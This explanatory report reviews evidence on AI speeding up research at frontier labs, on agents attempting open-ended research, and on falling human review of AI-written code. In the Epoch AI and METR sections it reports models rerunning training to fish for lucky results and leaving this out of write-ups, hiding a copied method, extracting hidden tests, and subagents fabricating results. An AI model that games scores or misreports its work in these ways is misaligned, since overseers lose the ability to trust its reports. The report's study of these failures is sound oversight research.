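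METR's work still counts as verification, because its staff examined the records themselves rather than repeating Anthropic's August statement that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Everyone else now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is a fair improvement, but a second team could not repeat the check. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for the full version, and backs Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

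### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now moving at 1.9 times its old rate, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first picked up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

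Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this leaves out the computing power researchers use for experiments. If a company's researchers suddenly produced twice as many testable ideas, the company would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power or move some from other work.

Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk:

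progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour doubles and research compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If research compute doubles and labour stays the same, progress is 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Doubling both makes progress exactly twice as fast, because the exponents add up to 1.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and Anthropic increases its research compute by the same factor. Progress becomes K times as fast, and based on the exponents, AI gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. If METR's 80% is the joint effect of the two, AI accounts for 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, and the extra research compute accounts for 36%. The other 20% is still unexplained.

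METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that the training run behind a released model is only the last step in a long and expensive process. Before it, a company uses computing power on experiments of various sizes, on generating artificial training data and on models it never releases. Anthropic could have kept its final training runs growing at the old rate while greatly increasing the compute it used for this earlier work. But research compute was presumably already growing before October 2025, so it would have had to start growing faster to explain any acceleration.

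Tadepalli's case is weakest on whether Anthropic actually added the research compute, because it rests largely on what a sensible company would have done. The incentive to add compute could be weaker than the simple formula suggests. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that the calculation assumes each additional unit of computing power costs the same as the last. In practice, Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and from paying customers. The more steeply the cost rises, the less research compute Anthropic would have added, and the more of the speedup should be credited to AI. However, METR's interviews offer some support for Tadepalli. One researcher at Anthropic described being held back only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

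Dividing up credit this way is also difficult if Anthropic bought the extra computing power *because* AI had made its researchers more productive. Neither change would then have happened without AI, and one could reasonably say that AI caused the whole speedup. METR may have had something like this in mind, though its reasons aren't public. Tadepalli's division is of more practical use for estimating how much the pace would drop if somebody limited research compute. The formula implies a large drop, and Tadepalli takes this as an argument for regulating compute.

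### From eight times the code to how much more research?

A few months before the assessment, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. He relied on a single public number, Anthropic's report that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

Eight times the code isn't eight times the research, because researchers also think, read, plan experiments and talk to each other. Kwa wanted to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total useful output has risen. The simplest version of the argument uses a formula of the same kind as Greenblatt's:

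output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Kwa bases the exponents on the assumption that researchers spent about half their time coding before they had AI. He also assumes, conservatively, that AI helps only with code. If code goes up eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula depends on an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, so Kwa tried a range of assumptions. The result hardly changed.

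| How well extra code substitutes for other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute, researchers who get faster at it soon turn to other things. To produce eight times as much code anyway, they must have become far faster with AI, which frees a lot of their time. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The two effects almost cancel out. Kwa points out that this is a coincidence, because 8 happens to be close to e², about 7.4.

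The estimate is more sensitive to doubts about the code itself. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more code than necessary. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is about 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is only about 2.

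Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things nobody would have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun. A commenter on Kwa's post described testing product ideas faster than before but finding good ones about as often.

Kwa settled on a provisional central estimate of about 2.5. In a note at the top of the post, Kwa warned that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but a second person had not.

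By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 in researchers' productivity would make research as a whole about 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa did not find this reassuring, because Anthropic's safety threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. If research compute grew eightfold while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast by the time AI alone had doubled it.

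### What people say about their own productivity

According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally put the uplift from the company's internal models at about twelvefold. A trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives reason to doubt such self-reports. METR randomly decided, task by task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it.

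AI systems have improved enormously since then, so we can infer little about today's agents from the 19% figure. METR tried to update the trial, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and it had trouble measuring how much time people spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence about how much.

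METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work a person gets done. The gain in value can be much smaller than the gain in speed, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without improving the project much.

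The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

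METR's survey is not a measurement of Anthropic. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, more than a third of respondents were academics or PhD students, and few people anywhere had access to models as strong as those Anthropic uses internally. Still, the survey suggests that a self-reported twelvefold uplift should be reduced considerably before anyone uses it in a formula, especially if the staff were thinking about speed.

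Cotra nevertheless reaches a similar number from the opposite direction. Capabilities grow partly through larger training runs and partly through better methods. If each contributed half of past progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better methods depend on both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and research compute hasn't grown any faster, researchers must be 2² to 3² times as productive, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

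Tadepalli's objection makes a large difference. If Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity, no squaring is needed, and an uplift of two to three times would be roughly enough before allowing for discoveries getting harder. That is close to Kwa's estimate. The public evidence therefore fits either AI having made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive over the past year, or AI having made them perhaps three times as productive while the company bought them a lot more computing power. The second explanation seems a little more likely because people often overrate their own gains, but Kwa's figure covers only coding and comes from the spring, before the latest internal models.

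### Less time to check

Cotra warns that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted the details. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that this might soon change.

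People who fear a loss of control see this speedup as shortening the time left to prepare. But an obedient model and a scheming one would produce the same acceleration factor if they wrote equally good code. And if Tadepalli is right, much of the speed still depends on how many computers managers decide to give to research.

Faster research affects checking more directly. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If its estimate is correct, Anthropic's models improved as much in that time as they once would have in 21 weeks. Any review of a model's behaviour or training code that takes a fixed number of weeks now finishes further behind the systems it is meant to cover. A company could make up for this with more reviewers or better tools, so speed alone doesn't prove that work is going unchecked.

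O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster engineers can prepare an experiment in hours rather than days, but they still have to wait for the cluster to run it, so the pressure moves to hardware and to verifying results. Repeating an experiment or testing a model for bad behaviour uses the same scarce computers as trying the next idea. Partway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped the check on how it divides computing power between capability and safety. That check would have provided some of the best evidence on whether verification or new ideas were getting priority.

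## What happened when AI agents were given research questions of their own

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed covers well-specified tasks, where someone has already chosen the goal and decided how to measure success. Many research questions aren't that well specified. In 2026 two groups tested what agents do when they have to work out for themselves how to reach an answer. Both times the agents ran many experiments but did far worse than the people who had worked on the same problems.

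### Two unpublished papers

Developers sometimes test AI-written research by submitting it to a conference to see whether the reviewers accept it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust this test. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that gets in.

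Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the answer. They gave each question to an agent and asked one of the original paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, to review the result as if for the conference.

One question was whether developers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by editing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had to produce a method for shifting traits, evidence on whether the traits could be combined, and a test on some behaviour it hadn't trained for.

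The other question concerned a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data stop resembling the old. The agent had to design a detector that could flag these drops without access to the correct answers, but would not flag harmless changes in the data. It also had to explain why its method suited this type of model in particular.

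Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for experiments, and web access. It could hand work to subagents, which are other copies of the model with their own instructions, and could check its remaining time and money at any point. It could also request reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form.

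The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper got a 1.

### Where the agents went wrong

Both reviewers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to what the human teams had first tried. But the agents abandoned those ideas after tests too small to be conclusive. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, never tried a fundamentally different one. It wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "proof by example", meaning that the agent had concluded from a few failures that nothing would work.

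Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first and tended to give up early, so it ended up with its weakest one. A good researcher might also have given up on the earlier ideas, but would probably have looked for another while there was still time.

The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but not more interesting. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools. Both agents used less than half of their model budgets, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review.

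The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, including repeated crashes on rented machines caused by a missing directory. Kirgis and colleagues had beforehand asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about what would go wrong expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

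Most of them also expected cherry-picked results, but Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

### How much weight the rejections can bear

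Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The idea for the test came from co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the team's essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology). Bias could have lowered the scores by a point or so, but it seems unlikely to have made the reviewers judge good papers this harshly, especially since the agents' own reviewer agreed that the papers weren't good enough.

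The software around the model is a more serious worry. A bug forced it to restart the detector agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding software. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the write-up. It found real data to test on, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

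After some early trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to improve the agents' software so that the same failures wouldn't recur. It overgeneralized from a single example and made sweeping changes that didn't address the underlying problems. This small attempt to have AI improve AI failed for much the same reason as the research.

### Inventing a training method

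*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers further train a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Each model received 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI models, and had no internet access. The score to beat was that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

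The comparison works as a fraction:

share of the human gain = (model's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

A model that invented something as good as SDPO would score 100%. Sol scored 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Comparing the methods after similar training time and counting only the legitimate part of the improvement reduced this to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5 scored 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

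This is a demanding standard, because SDPO is one of the ideas that worked and researchers try many that don't. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. The 2% may therefore be a poor guide to what Anthropic's own staff can get from their models.

The write-ups were worse than the results. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Training involves randomness, so the same method scores a little differently each time. If a useless method averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten runs will score about 53 on average, which looks like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of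 the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, because the transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. They leave open how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

Sol took part in both studies and behaved quite differently in each. On the detector question, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. When Epoch AI gave it a score to beat, it searched for lucky runs and left them out of its report. The score may have been part of the problem, but there were too few runs to prove anything.

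### Models that already knew the answer

Epoch AI also tested newer models that came out before it had finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method built on a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither model fully solved the task.

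These models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their higher scores can't show that they were better at inventing methods. The results do suggest that coming up with the idea isn't the only difficulty, since models that probably knew the method still didn't get the full gain from it. Fable 5 failed to match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

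Epoch AI has also tried to automate its staff's jobs by giving models tasks such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. People grade the results against the standard they would expect of a colleague. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested by November met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of test scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar problems, although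 these tasks are much more routine than writing a NeurIPS paper. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have them grade themselves.

### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Scores have risen much faster on tasks that a program can grade. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the problems in a standard test of software repair. It also cites METR's estimates that the length of software tasks AI can handle, measured by the time a person would need, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

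Part of the reason is that developers can train models directly on such tasks, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version works like this:

1. The developer collects problems with a program that can mark the answers, such as code with a set of tests.
2. The model attempts each problem several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
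4. The training software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward.
5. It adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely. Then it starts again with new problems.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the model shifts towards whatever it did in the two that worked, and nobody has to know why they worked. If all eight are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

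This method is poorly suited to open-ended research. Eight attempts at the detector question could cost up to $24,000 in model use alone. A program could check that each paper was nine pages long but not whether its question was worth asking, so the original authors would have to read all eight. If they rejected every one, the training wouldn't improve the model.

### What the signal can replace

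*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves. It claims that every self-improvement loop relies on some signal in place of human judgement, and Salvaggio's argument about the "self" in self-improvement starts from this claim. The survey ranks the signals by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated more improvement in loops with stronger signals.

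The rejected papers fit well with an older finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents did get outside feedback, most of it sound, and couldn't tell a fatal objection from a minor one. Chen and colleagues recognise a related gap in their own ranking. A signal can help to judge a piece of work, but someone first has to decide which work is worth judging. Their survey also covers only published research, which leaves out much of what happens inside the leading companies.

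*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) applies this thinking to claims of self-improving systems. It records which signal the developers use to accept each change, whether the headline result comes from the same tasks they used to select the changes, and how often they reran the whole loop. A claim based on Sol's lucky runs would do badly on the second check.

Even an automatic check can be weak. In June, METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one software task, Sol submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. A test suite checks only what its writers thought of, and it may run on a computer the agent can tamper with.

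### A proof that a program can check

Mathematics has stronger checks. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which in practice means nobody should expect a fast way to do it. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

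AI systems can do highly original work when someone has stated the goal exactly and any invalid step will be caught, so the rejected papers don't show that AI can't be creative. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture they had in mind, but that is much easier than checking the whole proof.

The proof shows that giving AI more autonomy doesn't have to mean less verification. An AI system could do nearly all the work on a theorem, and people would still have excellent grounds to believe the result. Very little AI research can be checked this way. A training method can work on small models and fail on large ones, and no program can yet prove that a model is honest.

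### What the failures mean for the two views

The agents' weak judgement is evidence against AI research soon becoming a loop that runs without people. An agent that gives up on its best ideas within hours and then argues that the problem is impossible can't run a research programme, however well it manages the computers. If a company left such agents alone for a year, they would probably spend a lot of money and produce little useful research.

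But a loop may not need much open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on it, as opposed to raising scores on well-defined measures. OpenAI says that Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna, and that this saved its researchers several weeks. Sol did so from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. That is compatible with Sol's 15% on Epoch AI's test, since post-training a model with known techniques doesn't require inventing new ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on GPT-5.6's capabilities and safety doesn't mention Sol's part in training Luna, so outsiders have little information about it.

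The misleading write-ups support the verification view more directly. A manager who read only the write-ups would have believed that both models had invented something useful, and might have built the next experiment on it. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

Epoch AI's test also gives some support to concerns about loss of control. Both models knew that their actions would inflate their scores, and neither reported this properly. People could still stop them, and competent reviewers caught the problem. But the transcripts were important evidence of what the models had been doing, and Fable 5's was unusually explicit. The same reviewers might have had much more trouble with a model that repeated runs in search of a lucky result without writing down why.

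### How long the limits are likely to hold

The models in both studies are already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues relied mainly on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since moved on to Fable 5.2. In Epoch AI's trials of its own work, the best score for an Anthropic model rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though two rounds of a small trial are weak evidence of a trend.

Some of the failures should disappear soon. A program can easily check whether an agent has kept to a page limit or used its budget, so developers can train for those things directly. Judgement will probably take longer, though it too shows signs of improving. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, whereas Fable introduced new ideas. Fable was also the best at exploiting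 loopholes in the task.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a similar automatically scored training task and found large gaps between models in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. The agents lacked these skills, among others, in the two rejected papers. But none of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and both contests had a clear score.

An AI reviewer that can reliably tell good research from bad could speed up progress on open-ended research, because developers could use its verdicts as the reward in training. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study repeatedly rejected both papers, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Someone could test fairly cheaply whether AI reviewers can tell the difference by giving them a mix of strong unpublished papers and weak ones. If the reviewers passed,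 the limits on judgement might not last long. If they failed and a company used them in training anyway, its agents would learn to write papers that impress a poor reviewer.

Relying on these limits to last more than a year or two would be unwise. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Epoch AI plans to expand its own test. Each round will need research that the newest models haven't seen, and people who know that research well and can spend days finding what an agent got wrong.

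## Whether people still read and understand AI-written code

The people who found the faults in the agents' rejected papers knew the research well and read the work closely. At the leading AI companies, agents now write most of the new code, and several employees have said that they or their colleagues no longer read much of it. The best measurements come from open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that reviewers there leave less than half as many comments per line as they did in early 2024. Much of that drop comes from changes getting longer, and comments are only a rough guide to understanding. The paper proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would have to explain their work to an examiner without help from AI.

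### How much of the code AI writes

Three companies have put the AI-generated share of their code at 75% or more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said this year that AI generates 75% of Google's new code and that engineers approve it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview that the share at OpenAI was 80%.

Anthropic says it can trace more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

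Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Articles later reported that this had happened at Anthropic, but Redwood Research argued in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it hadn't. The disagreement matters less now, since by Anthropic's stricter count Claude's share has risen from the low single digits to over 80% in little more than a year.

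These percentages don't measure how carefully anyone read the code, since an engineer can approve a change after an hour's study or a glance. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the test is good evidence that an AI reviewer adds something to human review. It is poor evidence that Claude could replace human reviewers, because it left out the bugs that people had caught and Claude might have missed.

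### What staff say about reading it

In September 2026 Daniel Selsam, a researcher who has been at OpenAI for almost five years, published a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, which warns that researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of work that models drive. Selsam adds that research staff throughout the company increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and admits to barely looking at raw code any more.

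Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first one produced. Roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. At Anthropic, one employee had gone about five months without writing any code. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

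Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has published a list of the steps companies go through as they adopt AI. He places Anthropic on the third step, where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. Anthropic is working towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

These remarks are from a handful of people, and nobody knows how typical they are. Anthropic chose which of its employees' comments to publish. Selsam's statement argues for a position, and most of it is about models that behave well only because they know someone is watching. Still, the remarks come from rival companies, and people don't usually exaggerate how little of their own work they check.

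People can read less code without understanding less, just as programmers who use higher-level languages don't need to read the machine code their computers run. But those programmers rely on a compiler, a program that translates code by fixed rules and that thousands of other people have tested. An AI agent may interpret the same request differently each time, so its users have more reason to check what it did.

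No leading AI company publishes a measure of whether its staff understand the code they approve. Bodkin and colleagues think figures like OpenAI's on how often people step in during an agent's task come closest. But a researcher might step in because a graph looks odd, without having read any of the code that produced it.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. A developer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits, and others can comment on particular lines before someone merges it.

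The study covers 2,135 projects from 224 organisations, 179 of which are AI developers. The other 45 are larger or more general organisations, such as Google and Microsoft, and the study includes only their AI projects. It compares October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use.

The share of pull requests with some trace of AI, such as a label that Claude Code adds, rose from 3% at the end of 2025 to about 17% by the second quarter of 2026. The real share of pull requests made with AI must be higher, because many tools leave no trace. Over the whole period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted each quarter rose by a median of 183%.

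Bodkin and colleagues measured attention as the number of comments people attached to specific lines per thousand lines added or deleted. They included only merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author had reviewed, and only comments made within eight weeks of submission. They excluded bots, and they counted at most 20 comments from any one reviewer on a pull request so that a few long arguments wouldn't distort the result.

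| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected | June 2026, high-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The early 2024 column leaves out the high-volume accounts, and the last two rows are calculated from the monthly totals in the study's appendix. Those rows make the result look less dramatic. On pull requests with no detected AI, comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. The rest of the drop in comments per line comes from pull requests being 65% longer. Reviewers also commented about as often on pull requests with detected AI as on those without.

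How bad this is depends on what the extra lines do. Some may be padding, which METR allowed for when estimating productivity and which a reviewer can reasonably skim. But if the extra lines add functionality, each piece of it is getting less attention. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the figures suggest reduced attention, which seems right.

Comment counts also miss a lot of checking. The study counts only comments by other people, so a developer who reads every line an agent wrote before submitting it doesn't appear in the data. The count leaves out review summaries and office conversations. An AI reviewer may have fixed the small faults first, leaving people with less to comment on. But someone can also leave five comments about variable names without understanding the algorithm.

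The figures for high-volume accounts look much worse. Bodkin and colleagues use the term "fleet operators" for accounts that submit pull requests in bulk using automation, and identified 42 that had merged at least 300 in a single quarter. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of their pull requests that a person reviewed fell from about half to a fifth. In June 2026 alone, they merged around 6,200 pull requests without human review, compared with about 1,200 in the whole first quarter of 2024.

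Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume and didn't check whether they used AI, so some may be simple scripts that repeatedly make the same trivial update. The drop also nearly disappears among the 332 projects active in every quarter studied. People reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' pull requests in those projects in June 2026, not far below the early 2024 level, although the rate had dipped below 30% in February. Most of the unreviewed work therefore comes from new or previously quiet projects, and established projects don't seem to have abandoned review.

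All of this evidence comes from open-source code, and the leading companies keep most of their code private. They might review it more carefully because more depends on it, or less carefully because they have automated more of the work.

### Losing the skill to check

People who do less of the work themselves may become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. When a company automates the routine part of a job, it usually leaves a person to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. That person then has to handle the hardest moments in the job with less practice than someone who did the work by hand every day.

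Bainbridge also noticed that this loss may not affect a company for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they bring skills that their successors will have had no chance to learn. Many senior AI researchers are in a similar position, because they learned to debug code before agents could do it for them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning such skills in the first place. They recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant that could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

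The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. They scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The gap in scores was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on debugging, the skill a person needs when an agent's code doesn't work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

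Scores varied widely with how developers used the assistant. Four let it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer than the first group. Two others had it write the code, then asked it how the code worked, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. But the pattern suggests that someone can use AI heavily and still learn if they try to understand the result.

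The experiment is decent evidence about people learning something new over an hour or so. It is weaker evidence about Bainbridge's concern, whether experts lose skills they already have. The assistant was also GPT-4o, an old chat model that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require even less thought from the user.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI assistance, but its tests can't establish that AI caused the change.

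### An examination without AI

Bodkin and colleagues want companies to test understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors spend months inside a company, following what its researchers produce. They periodically choose one contribution, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or an experiment's conclusion. A contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, no matter how much of it agents did.

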